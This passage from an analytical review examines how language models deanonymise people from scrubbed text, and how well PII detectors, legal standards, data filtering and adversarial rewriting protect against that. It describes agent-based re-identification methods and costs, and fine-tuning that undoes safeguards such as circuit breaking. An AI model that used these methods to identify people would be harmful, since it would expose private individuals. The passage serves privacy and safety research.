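Models sometimes make such links without being asked to identify anyone. In another of Ko and colleagues' tests, a user asked for an ordinary business analysis of two tables that had one person in common. Claude 4.5 linked that person's two records in 70–80% of cases, while GPT-5 did so in at most 25%. The tables had only ten rows each, which made the overlap easy to notice.

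Unlike the classical program, language models can also work from ordinary prose. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers had a model summarise each user's posts and remove names, handles and other direct identifiers, then asked an agent with web search to find the person. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of the names it gave were correct, and it gave no name in 86 cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

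In a second test, Lermen and colleagues started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's scrubbed account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. Models condensed the accounts into short descriptions, a search program selected the most similar ones, and stronger models compared these candidates and gave a confidence level for each answer. The researchers accepted only the answers with the highest confidence, so that 99% of accepted answers were right. At that level of precision, an adaptation of the Netflix method correctly identified 0.1% of the people, similarity search alone identified 4.4%, and the full procedure identified 45.1%.

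The jump from 0.1% to 45.1% overstates how much better the models are at matching. The Netflix method needs structured data, so the researchers described each person with a checklist of 332 items such as employers, cities and programming languages, while the models could also use everything else in the posts. When both methods used film opinions that a model had extracted from Reddit posts, recall at 99% precision rose only from zero to 2.8%. Here too, the results depended heavily on how much information the two sets of posts shared. At 90% precision, the models found 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

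A larger crowd offered limited protection, as it did with location data. When the pool of Hacker News users grew from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% to 55%. But every person in this test had an account in the pool. In practice many targets would not, and each of them is an opportunity for a false match. If π is the share of targets who have a match, then

precision = π × R / (π × R + π × W + (1 − π) × F)

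where R is recall, W is the share of matchable people for whom the method picks the wrong account, and F is the share of unmatchable people for whom it picks any account at all. Suppose R is 50% and both W and F are 0.5%. Precision is 99% if everyone has a match but only 50% if one person in a hundred does.

From another test on Reddit histories, Lermen and colleagues estimate that their method could find about 9% of matchable people at 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. By the formula, this requires an F of at most about one in a million. Their test included only about 5,000 unmatchable people, too few to measure such a low rate, so the estimate is much less certain than the results for cases where matches are common.

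### The redacted Anthropic interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which professionals told an AI interviewer how they used AI at work, after redacting some identifying details. In 125 of them, the interviewer asked scientists to describe a recent research project. This made the scientists easier to trace, because scientists publish their projects.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected the 24 scientists who seemed to mention published work and had a model with web search look for it. Li confirmed a matching publication for six of them. Some of the publications were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee, while the others narrowed the search to a list of co-authors. An attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 of the scientists. Their agent named 11, and they judged nine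 of the names correct. Ko and colleagues also found six, but the overlap between the groups is unknown because the researchers kept the names private.

Li reported the problem to Anthropic, which replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

These successes are a small part of the dataset. The nine scientists Lermen and colleagues reported identifying make up 27% of the group they tried but 7% of all 125. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched for all 1,250 interviewees, and repeated runs kept producing the same name for 43 of them (3.4%). None of the researchers had a list of the true names to check against.

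Wen and Li created 822 artificial interviews about real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names. A model wrote the interviews from facts on the people's websites, and reviewers redacted names and other direct identifiers. The five best setups, which included Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, correctly named 47–48% of the people.

The researchers then took 143 interviews that at least one model had solved and masked any remaining names of people, places and organisations with a standard tool. Average accuracy fell only from 75% to 62%, and in 85% of these interviews at least one of the twelve setups could still identify the person. The tool changed less than half a percent of the text because the first redaction had left few names to remove. A combination of details, such as a job, a project and a period of time, usually identified the person.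 Paraphrasing the masked text lowered average accuracy to 46%. Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered it to 34%, but some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

### Easy targets, memory and abstention

The people in these tests are easier to find than most. The Hacker News users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes their recall too high. Wen and Li's subjects had sought publicity, but the models' success still varied widely by occupation. Counting only confident answers, the models found professors 51% of the time on average but actors only 6%. A professor's university, field and publications are all online and together identify one person, while an actor shares each film credit with a large cast.

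A model may also recognise someone it learned about in training. Staab and colleagues tested whether models had memorised Reddit comments by giving them the beginnings of 720 comments and asking them to continue. The models reproduced almost nothing except jokes, web addresses and other widely copied text, so they probably hadn't memorised the comments. The researchers could not run this test on Anthropic's models, and a model might still know other facts about the writer.

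Wen and Li tested that possibility by switching off web search. Three strong open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, still named 15–28% of the interviewees. With search on, one of them, Kimi K3, had often searched for the right name before it appeared in any search result. Without search, it still identified 81% of those interviewees, compared with 25% of those whose names it had first found online. This is inference, because the model still had to work out whom a nameless interview described, but much of the auxiliary information came from training. The results may therefore not generalize well to people who have left few traces in training data or on the web.

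Many attempts produced no name. Lermen and colleagues' agent gave none for 22 of the 33 scientists. Ko and colleagues identified only one person from 30 masked ChatGPT conversations, and most of the other conversations narrowed the search only to a broad group. If a model wasn't trying to answer, its failure is weak evidence that the text revealed too little. When Wen and Li instructed models not to identify anyone, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no correct names, but the right name appeared in its search results for 62% of the interviews. Someone else could run the same search without the instruction.

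### The Swiss court rulings

The clearest negative result comes from *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023), which tested whether models could name people in anonymised rulings of Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. The models identified one person across 7,673 rulings. The court, which knows who the parties are, checked the guesses itself.

The models could do much better with well-known people. When Nyffenegger and colleagues masked the names in Wikipedia biographies, GPT-4 recovered at least part of the name 71% of the time. Most people in court cases are far more obscure, and the researchers did not know how many of the rulings contained enough information to identify anyone. The court test also gives little evidence about GPT-4, the strongest model they used, because they tried it on only 50 rulings and it kept replying that the person was not mentioned in the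 text.

They also examined seven rulings that they had linked to newspaper reports by hand. No model could name any of the people from the ruling alone. When a search program supplied passages from relevant articles, GPT-4 got at least part of the name right in five of the seven cases. The researchers had made this easier by collecting about a hundred articles on each case, partly by searching for the person's name, which a real investigator wouldn't have known.

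*A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) still cites the study as evidence that current risks are low for well-anonymised Swiss rulings, while noting a possible future threat. But the study used models from 2023, and for most of the test they had no access to outside information. Today's agents can search for press coverage themselves, as they searched for publications in the interview studies. Nyffenegger and colleagues expected such tools to raise the risk and urged courts to repeat these tests regularly before publishing rulings. Better search would matter most for cases that newspapers have covered, but the researchers found that rulings could rarely be linked to their press coverage.

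## The case that removal works well enough

Defenders of removal expect results like the one name recovered from 7,673 court rulings. They concede that a determined investigator with the right newspaper archive might have identified more of the parties. But they judge scrubbing by whether recovery is likely and easy, because recovery is never impossible from a dataset worth sharing. A hospital that waits for perfect anonymity will never release records to researchers, and patients will miss out on whatever the research would have found. By the same reasoning, a developer who removes most of the material on a dangerous subject from training data has achieved something, even if a model could still infer a few of the missing facts.

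### Risk instead of possibility

El Emam, whose 1% estimate for uniqueness in location data was far too low, has a stronger case in his own field of health records. His method splits the risk into two parts:

P(re-identification) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

Suppose each patient in a dataset has the same postcode area, birth year and sex as at least ten others. Someone who knows these details about a patient then has at most a one in eleven chance (about 9%) of picking the right record. If the data goes only to researchers who sign a contract and accept audits, the chance that anyone tries might be one in ten, which brings the overall risk below 1%. For data on the open web, El Emam assumes that somebody will try, so the publisher has to coarsen the records further to reach the same level of risk.

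*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam et al., 2011) found 14 published attacks, which had re-identified about a quarter of the records on average. But most of the targeted data was poorly scrubbed. Only one attack was on health data scrubbed to a recognised standard, and it correctly identified 2 of 15,000 patients. The investigators had found 28 apparent matches in a commercial database, and 26 of them were wrong.

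In *Big Data and Innovation, Setting the Record Straight* (2014), Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's privacy commissioner, and Daniel Castro of the think tank ITIF argue that press coverage of such attacks had given de-identification an undeserved reputation for failure. Their main example of good practice is a dataset of about 113,000 patients that El Emam's team prepared for a public forecasting contest. The team estimated the risk of re-identification at 0.84%, well below the 5% limit it had set.

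### Legal tests of anonymity

Neither United States nor European Union law requires that re-identification be impossible, which supports the defenders' basic point.

US health-privacy rules (HIPAA) give hospitals two ways to de-identify records. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital must delete 18 kinds of identifier, including names, email addresses and record numbers. It must reduce dates to the year and postcodes to their first three digits, which it may keep only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under Expert Determination, a qualified statistician must conclude that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient using the records and other reasonably available information. The rules set no number for "very small".

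The checklist works well on the quasi-identifiers that Sweeney exploited, since reducing the birth date to the year leaves very few people unique. Prose is harder to scrub. *CURA* (2026), a paper on predicting patients' risks from clinical notes, describes hospital discharge summaries that meet the Safe Harbor standard. Underscores replace the protected details, but the notes still summarise the course of the illness, the treatments and the follow-up plans.

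The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous information. Under its Recital 26, a person is identifiable if the holder of the data or anyone else could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used". Relevant factors include the cost and time required, the technology available and technological developments. In December 2024 the EU's data protection authorities extended this test to AI models. They consider a model anonymous only if the likelihood of getting personal data out of it, by deliberate extraction or ordinary queries, is insignificant.

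In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that records with codes in place of names can be personal data for the organisation that holds the key, but not for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar idea into the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, describes as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states' governments agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition and add standards for replacing names with codes. They still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament, so the test in Recital 26 stands for now.

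### The critics' answer

Narayanan, who had helped match the Netflix ratings to names, and his Princeton colleague Edward Felten replied to Cavoukian and Castro in *No Silver Bullet* (2014). They argue that the low percentages reflect how much researchers attempted and reveal little about how many people an attacker could identify. Cavoukian and Castro had noted that the Netflix researchers confidently identified only two of 480,189 customers, or 0.0004%. But those researchers were giving a demonstration, and had compared the ratings with only about fifty IMDb profiles. Two out of fifty is 4%, and the actual success rate depends on how many of the fifty were Netflix customers in the dataset.

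Narayanan and Felten make a similar objection to the 0.84% estimate for the contest data. To calculate it, El Emam's team had to assume how much an attacker would know about a patient, and a relative or employer may know more. Narayanan and Felten also point out that nobody had demonstrated an effective way to anonymise detailed location data, which fits the later results from Nagoya.

Their objection to the percentages is sound, but it doesn't show that the true risk is high. The defence is still strong for a table with a few coarse fields, because an attacker has little to match. It is weaker for location traces and free text. The attack that identified 2 of 15,000 patients compared a few fields with a commercial database. The AI agents that worked from location traces and forum posts could search the open web for a few dollars per person. Both factors in El Emam's formula rise when attempts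 become this cheap. A regulator who applies Recital 26 has to take that into account, so a dataset that passed the test in 2014 might fail it today.

### How developers scrub personal data now

Most personal data in a training corpus reaches the developer as web text, and scrubbing it usually means searching for recognisable patterns. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (SK Telecom, 2026) describes the process for a 688-billion-parameter model from a South Korean telecoms company. Software searches the text the company collected itself, mainly for email addresses and numbers such as phone numbers. It replaces each one with a placeholder showing the type of detail removed, so the surrounding sentence can still be used for training. SK Telecom doesn't scrub public datasets again because it says their publishers have already done so. That matters because the model's English web text, mostly from a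 public collection, supplied more than three times as much text in the first stage of training as the company's own Korean collection.

Reflection, an American developer, makes a stronger claim. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the company scrubbed sensitive personal information across all its pretraining data, but the description gives no error rate.

SK Telecom's software would find no email address or phone number in the nurse's forum post, so it would probably leave the whole post unchanged, including her name. Some tools look for more types of personal information. *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes software for preparing the smaller datasets that developers use after pretraining. The software replaces names with realistic fake ones, because a placeholder in the middle of a sentence makes the text less useful. It ignores dates and locations unless users turn on a setting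 for clinical or legal text.

Detection rates depend on the text. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) reports a test on a program that processes résumés. Simple pattern matching caught 88.9% of personal details but missed every name it hadn't been given in advance. Presidio, an open-source detector from Microsoft, caught 100%.

Presidio did much worse on longer and messier text. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, ran it on medical and legal conversations based on real Reddit questions, into which they had inserted invented personal details. The rates were the same for both kinds of conversation:

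| Type of detail | Share that Presidio masked | Share of its masks that were correct detections |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 100% |
| Phone number | 99% | 99% |
| Person's name | 100% | 69% |
| Location | 62% | 56% |
| Date | 100% | 13% |

Presidio left 38% of location mentions readable. It masked 53% with the correct label and another 9% with a wrong one, such as a person's name. Furukawa and Oprea write that nearly half remained unmasked, which fits the 53% figure, but the mislabeled 9% are hidden too.

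A miss rate for single mentions understates the exposure of a person who appears several times. If the detector masks each mention with probability r, the chance that at least one of n mentions survives is

1 − rⁿ

If r is 62% and a text mentions the same town three times, the chance that the detector misses at least one mention is 1 − 0.62³, or 76%. The formula assumes the misses are independent. In practice, a detector that misses an unusual place name once will probably miss it again, which makes the true figure lower.

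Excessive masking also causes problems. Presidio found every date, but it also masked quantities of medication and other numbers that resembled dates. A model that Furukawa and Oprea trained on the scrubbed medical conversations learned to write placeholders itself. When a task required personal details that the user had supplied, such as editing an email to a doctor, only 64% of its responses were free of placeholders.

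### Why these leaks are memorisation

Details that the detector misses stay in the training data, and a model may memorise them. To measure memorisation, Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the unscrubbed medical conversations. They then gave it a person's name and searched its most probable continuations for that person's email address. The right address was among the top fifty candidates 15.9% of the time, compared with 7.9% before fine-tuning.

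The original model had never seen these invented people, but it could still infer some addresses because many resembled their owners' names. Fine-tuning on records that contained the addresses raised the rate by eight percentage points, which Furukawa and Oprea attribute to memorisation. For cities, the rate rose from 11.1% to 15.7%. Dates of birth hardly leaked, at 0.2%.

Memorisation and inference call for different remedies. A detector that caught every mention of an address would prevent any model, however capable, from memorising it, but would not prevent the model from inferring it from the remaining clues. A missed town name is therefore evidence of a poor detector, not evidence that scrubbing fails because the remaining text contains such clues. Nor does perfect detection of email addresses show that a model can't infer where their owners live. Both kinds of leak matter to the person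 concerned, but defenders of removal can reasonably treat memorisation as an engineering problem.

### Removing a dangerous subject

The strongest evidence for removal comes from a biology experiment. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to make open-weight models that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Developers can't rely on teaching an open-weight model to refuse, because users can retrain it. As a harmless stand-in for the dangerous knowledge, the researchers used the subjects covered by WMDP-Bio, a public test on topics such as virology and the genetic modification of viruses.

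Their filter has two stages:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects. A simple program then searched the whole corpus for the terms and kept every document that contained fewer than two of them. About 92% of the documents passed at this stage.
2. A small language model, trained on 198,184 labelled examples to recognise the unwanted subjects, read the remaining documents and removed those it scored above a set threshold.

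Because the expensive second stage handled only the flagged documents, it used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model did.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of general web text followed by 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialised material. One model received unfiltered data. For another, the researchers used only the first stage of the filter and removed every document it flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the general text and 9.36% in the specialised text. A third model received the same filtered general text, but the researchers applied both stages to the specialised text and removed only 4.96% of it.

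The second stage thus cleared almost half of the flagged specialised documents as harmless, which the list of terms alone could not do. But a developer who is willing to lose the harmless documents doesn't need the second stage. Removing them also reduces redundancy, since clues to the missing facts are likely to appear in documents on neighbouring topics.

The filtered models scored close to chance on fill-in questions about the unwanted subjects. O'Brien and colleagues found no noticeable loss of general ability in tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside biology.

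### Why multiple-choice scores mislead

The fill-in questions matter because a model can do well on multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. Each WMDP-Bio question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%.

If a model knows a share k of the answers and gets the rest right at a rate g by guessing, its score is

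s = k + (1 − k) × g

The researchers trained their unfiltered model until it scored about 50% on the public test. If it guessed randomly when it didn't know the answer, it knew a third of the answers. If it guessed as well as someone who always picks the longest option, it knew only about 7%. In that case, a filter that removed all of that knowledge might lower the score only slightly.

O'Brien and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For 1,076 questions, they also hid the list of options, so the model had to assign a probability to each answer separately, with a correction for length. It therefore couldn't compare the options and pick the one that looked most like a correct answer. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one but stayed above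 chance. The researchers suspect that general test-taking tricks account for some of the difference between the two formats.

### Retraining the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues next tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the 24,453 documents for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models remained well behind the unfiltered one. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its own internal processing of harmful text. It wore off quickly even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

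This is good evidence that the knowledge was absent and not just hidden. If the filtered models had inferred it from the rest of the corpus, a little fine-tuning should have brought it out.

In absolute terms, however, 10,000 steps is a modest obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which anyone with a small budget can rent. The researchers think suitable documents would be harder to obtain than computing power, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create. But that money went on harmless research material, and nobody has established how much text an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

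Two features of the experiment also favoured the filter. First, its key terms came from documents that WMDP's creators had assembled on the tested subjects, so the filter matched the test unusually well. A developer who has to decide what counts as dangerous would not have such documents to work from. Second, the models were small, only briefly trained, and less capable than other open models of their size. The result shows that weak models did not reconstruct the missing biology, but not what a much stronger model would do with the same corpus.

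### Supplying the missing knowledge

Models trained on filtered data could still use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had a language model write a question about each that was hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who had the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one. They still had the reading ability and general biology needed to use the facts that filtering had removed.

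Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstracts, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers add that anyone who can find the right paper could also read it without a model's help. They suggest that companies that keep control of their models may have an advantage, because they could give trusted users access to a separate database of sensitive biology.

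The researchers also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false information. They had a language model rewrite the 24,453 documents, either with subtle errors or as obvious nonsense, and added these versions to the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. Because the documents were false, the researchers suspect that they helped the models guess better by making them familiar with biological language. The language model also rewrote each document separately, which probably left the filtered models without any consistent false belief.

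### Why a person's traits may be harder to remove

Filtering suppresses some things better than others. Models trained without toxic text are not consistently harder to turn toxic than other models. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

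A person's traits are hard to filter for some of the same reasons that tendencies are. Papers on virus engineering are easy to find because they use technical terms, but no comparable vocabulary marks posts by people who live in Melbourne or are 35. The clues are turns of phrase and mentions of hook turns and school exams, scattered through posts about other things. Interpreting these clues also takes only ordinary knowledge, so to stop a model from linking hook turns to Melbourne, a developer would have to remove harmless facts about the city's roads.

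A long technical procedure also contains more information than a personal trait, so scattered hints are less likely to give it away. Suppose a laboratory method has ten steps with four equally plausible options for each. There are 4¹⁰ possible versions, so someone who doesn't know the method lacks 20 bits of information. If the rest of the corpus supplies 5 of them, Fano's inequality implies that any guesser will get the complete method wrong at least 1 − (5 + 1)/20, or 70%, of the time. A writer's sex is at most one bit, so a single strong clue can be enough to infer it.

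This advantage lasts only while specialised knowledge stays concentrated in a few sources. If textbooks and news reports repeat a fact, or it follows from widely taught principles, a filter has to remove far more text to get rid of it.

### Filtering as censorship

Some critics object to filtering because it works. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that a method for keeping weapons knowledge out of a model can also keep out knowledge of a massacre or an opposition party. They consider filtering the deepest form of control but also the most demanding, since it requires access to the training process and a great deal of computing power. Even a user who can talk a model out of a refusal can't retrieve what the model never learned. The resistance to retraining that O'Brien and colleagues count as a success would also make censorship harder to undo.

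Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies begin by filtering out "problematic" information and compiling lists of sensitive keywords. They also note that Western models give more censored answers in Simplified Chinese, which they attribute to the Chinese government's influence over the text available for training. In that case, the government has in effect filtered the corpus before the developer collects it, and the developer may not know.

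Ball and Hackemann show that censors want to use filtering, but they have weaker evidence of how well it works. For example, Chinese chatbots that refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre may have learned about it and then been trained to refuse. Filtering's main weakness as a safeguard would also limit it as censorship, because a user could paste a banned account of the massacre into a filtered model and ask about it. To prevent that, the censor would need a second safeguard, such as training the model to refuse. Ball and Hackemann call for competition between models, better audits and public education, not an end to alignment research.

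## The case for scrubbing against a strong guesser

Advocates of adversarial anonymisation accept that masking tools miss clues such as mentions of hook turns or Swiss army basic training. But a model that can infer a home town from a clue can also identify the clue, so an editor can change it.

### How the loop works

In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a procedure. It needs a guesser and an editor, both language models, and a list of attributes to protect, such as age and location.

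1. The guesser reads the text and tries to infer each attribute on the list.
2. It explains which clues led to each guess.
3. The editor receives the text and the explanations, and rewrites the revealing passages by deleting a clue or making it vaguer.
4. The guesser starts again on the new version, without access to the earlier ones.
5. The loop stops when the guesser can't infer anything on the list, or after a fixed number of rounds.

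If tᵢ is the text after i rounds, then

tᵢ₊₁ = Edit(tᵢ, Guess(tᵢ))

The guesser gets only the current version of the text because an outsider would see only the published one. In one example, the first round removed direct references to the writer's sex and the second removed subtler wording. After that, the guesser could no longer infer the writer's sex with any certainty.

Rewriting also has an advantage over masking, since a visible blank shows an attacker where to look. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports a small trial of 100 queries in which a model recovered 1.53% of the values replaced by placeholders and none of those replaced by realistic substitutes.

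### Results on Reddit profiles

Staab and colleagues tested the loop with 13 language models. Their main test used 426 Reddit profiles of up to about 700 words each, taken from the earlier attribute-inference study. GPT-4 then acted as the outsider and guessed eight attributes from each scrubbed profile.

| Treatment | Attributes GPT-4 guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 86.7% |
| Microsoft's masking tool | 66.3% |
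| Loop with GPT-4, three rounds | 45.3% |
| Loop with GPT-4, five rounds | 41.6% |

The loop also did less damage to the text than the masking tool. Fifty people rated 200 scrubbed samples, half from each method, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The loop averaged 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for preserving the meaning, while the tool averaged 0.38 and 0.47. More rounds of the loop gave more protection but preserved less of the meaning, with that score falling from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

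When GPT-4 rewrote the profiles without the guesser's feedback, five rounds gave less protection than two rounds with it.

More than 40% of the guesses were still correct after five rounds, partly because broad facts are hard to hide. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the right city 1.3% of the time, compared with 24.6% after the masking tool, but it still named the right country 46.1% of the time, compared with 59.2%. As with the towns and counties in the earlier calculation, a less specific fact takes fewer bits to reveal. Some correct guesses also need no real evidence. A model will guess that someone discussing shades of lipstick is a woman, and will usually be right, even if the editor has removed every mention of the writer's sex. Accuracy on such attributes can't fall to zero unless the editor changes the topic.

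Later results are less favourable. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2. On Reddit-style questions and answers, the attacker got 65.0% of attributes right from the original text, 41.1% after the masking tool and 36.5% after the loop, so the loop led by less than five points. Its lead was much larger on SynthPAI, the dataset of invented commenters, where the attacker got 49.9% right after the masking tool and 33.4% after the loop.

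Shen and colleagues propose removing only the clues that the writer's purpose doesn't require. Someone asking for career advice, for instance, may have to mention their job. Their method preserved more of the text than the loop did, but on SynthPAI it left 41.0% of attributes guessable.

In the tests by Staab and colleagues, larger models balanced privacy and usefulness better, though even models that people can run on their own machines did better than the masking tool. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that with smaller local models the loop is prone to "utility collapse", because nothing in it checks whether an edit's benefit justifies the loss of usefulness. This makes it harder to scrub a private text without first sending it to an AI company.

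### Why counting masked words misleads

Developers of masking tools often measure span recall, the share of revealing passages that a tool finds and masks. Staab and colleagues show the flaw in this measure with an invented comment: "I was 9 when the first iPhone was released. Now I am 25".

Both halves reveal the writer's age. If a tool masks only the second, a reader can still work out the age from the first half and the date of the comment, because the first iPhone went on sale in June 2007 and a child who was nine then was born in 1997 or 1998. If the tool masks only the first, the second still states the age. In either case, the tool has a span recall of 50% but doesn't hide the writer's age.

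The problem gets worse with redundancy. If n passages each reveal a fact on their own, a tool that misses one of them scores

span recall = (n − 1) / n

If ten passages reveal the same fact and the tool removes nine of them, it scores 90%, but the remaining passage still fully exposes the fact. Staab and colleagues therefore count an attribute as protected only if a strong model can't infer it from the whole text.

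Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, extended this test to every person a document mentions. Their collection has 675 documents, 1,712 people and 7,040 personal details. Let Oᵢ be the number of details about person i that a reader could infer from the original, and Aᵢ the number that an attacker can still infer after scrubbing. There are two ways to score the result:

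collective protection = 1 − ΣAᵢ / ΣOᵢ

individual protection = the average of (1 − Aᵢ / Oᵢ) over all people

Suppose a ruling reveals eight details about the applicant and two about a witness, and scrubbing hides all of the applicant's details but none of the witness's. Collective protection is 80%, but individual protection is only 50%, because the witness has none.

On 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, a conventional masking model hid 99.7% of direct identifiers, but an attacker running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still infer about two-thirds of the personal details.

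The loop's results depended on the kind of document. With GPT-4.1, it protected 87% of details in short online posts, more than any other method tested, but only 36% in the court judgments. One reason is that the loop protects a single chosen person, here the applicant, while each judgment mentions about four people. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it protected 47% of the applicants' details, compared with 36% for everyone together. Since 47% is still poor, the length of the judgments, about fifteen times that of the posts, probably also matters.

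Oh and colleagues got better results on the judgments with a simpler method, which was to give GPT-4.1 a list of categories and tell it to redact anything in them. This protected 67% of details but left the text less usable than the loop did. So a list can still work well when a capable model applies it, and a guesser's feedback doesn't always improve on it.

### Business and government secrets

Organisations also want to hide information other than personal traits, such as the terms of a negotiation. In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) tested this kind of redaction on 514 texts, mostly emails from the energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state. They wrote 187 confidentiality policies and listed 8,053 propositions, each a single fact that a reader could infer from one of the original texts. A good redactor removes the facts that are sensitive under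 the policies and keeps the rest.

The researchers compared masking with a version of the loop in which a model rewrites the text to comply with the policy. GPT-4.1-mini then judged which facts a reader could still infer. Among eleven models, GPT-5-mini removed the largest share of sensitive facts, and Claude Sonnet 4 had one of the best balances:

| Model and method | Sensitive facts removed | Harmless facts kept |
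|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, masking | 41.8% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, one rewrite | 63.4% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, two rewrites | 80.9% | 37.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, masking | 44.6% | 78.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one rewrite | 59.5% | 68.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, two rewrites | 68.5% | 55.8% |

These figures are less impressive than the 80.9% suggests. A program that deleted facts at random would remove sensitive and harmless ones at the same rate, so its scores for removing sensitive facts and keeping harmless ones would add up to about 100%. For GPT-5-mini, the sum is 118% with masking, 121% after one rewrite and 119% after two. Rewriting removed many more sensitive facts than masking did, but mostly because it removed more facts of both kinds.

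However, the measure of harmless facts is strict. After GPT-4.1 rewrote the texts once, only 55% of the harmless facts survived, but a model rated the overall meaning as 80% similar to the original. The judge may also have missed some leaks. Jeon and colleagues found that it made few mistakes about facts the original texts supported, but a stronger reader might infer more from the redacted versions.

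### Turning an attack into a list of suspects

A publisher can't judge from an attack's average success rate how exposed the next document is. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) uses an attack to produce a list of people who might be the subject of a given document, with a guarantee of how often such lists contain the right person.

The auditor first chooses an attacker, for example a language model with access to a database of profiles, that assigns a probability to every candidate. The auditor then runs it on n calibration documents whose subjects are known. For each one, the auditor adds up the probabilities from the most likely candidate down to the true person. This total measures how far down the ranking the search had to go. After sorting the n totals from smallest to largest, the auditor takes number k as the threshold, where

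k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and α is the tolerated error rate. For a new document, the list contains every candidate whose total is no higher than the threshold. The guarantee is

P(the true person is on the list) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 calibration documents and an α of 10%, k is 90. If the new document comes from the same source as the others, its total is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true person is on the list. This holds even if the attacker's probabilities are inaccurate.

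It does require exchangeability, meaning that the new document is statistically no different from the calibration documents. The attacker must also stay the same, including its prompt, tools and background information. When Huang and colleagues calibrated an attacker that had ten other posts by each blogger and then tested one that had a single post, coverage fell to 83.5%, short of the 95% target. Finally, the true person has to be among the candidates. If that fails with probability ρ, the guarantee weakens to

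P(the true person is on the list) ≥ (1 − ρ)(1 − α)

The guarantee is also an average over documents, so some kinds of document may do worse.

The more an attacker already knows, the shorter the list of candidates. For a set of 1,268 court cases, an attacker with only basic case data typically had to list all of them. With keywords from each case, the list usually shrank to one. When the release also dealt with quasi-identifiers, the list typically grew to four.

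A long list is weak evidence of safety, although a short one is a clear warning. In a test on 1,000 biographies, the typical list had 264 names, yet the attacker's first guess was right 36% of the time. A publisher who assumed the risk was one in 264 would underestimate it almost a hundredfold. The lists are long because they must also cover cases where the attacker is badly wrong, and Huang and colleagues caution against reading their length as a probability of re-identification.

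### Hiding companies from a model that reads the news

Finance researchers report one of the clearest successes of scrubbing. They test whether a language model can predict share prices from news, but when an article is old, the model's training data may include what happened to the company afterwards. This look-ahead bias makes the model's predictions seem better than they are. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) proposed removing company details from the news text.

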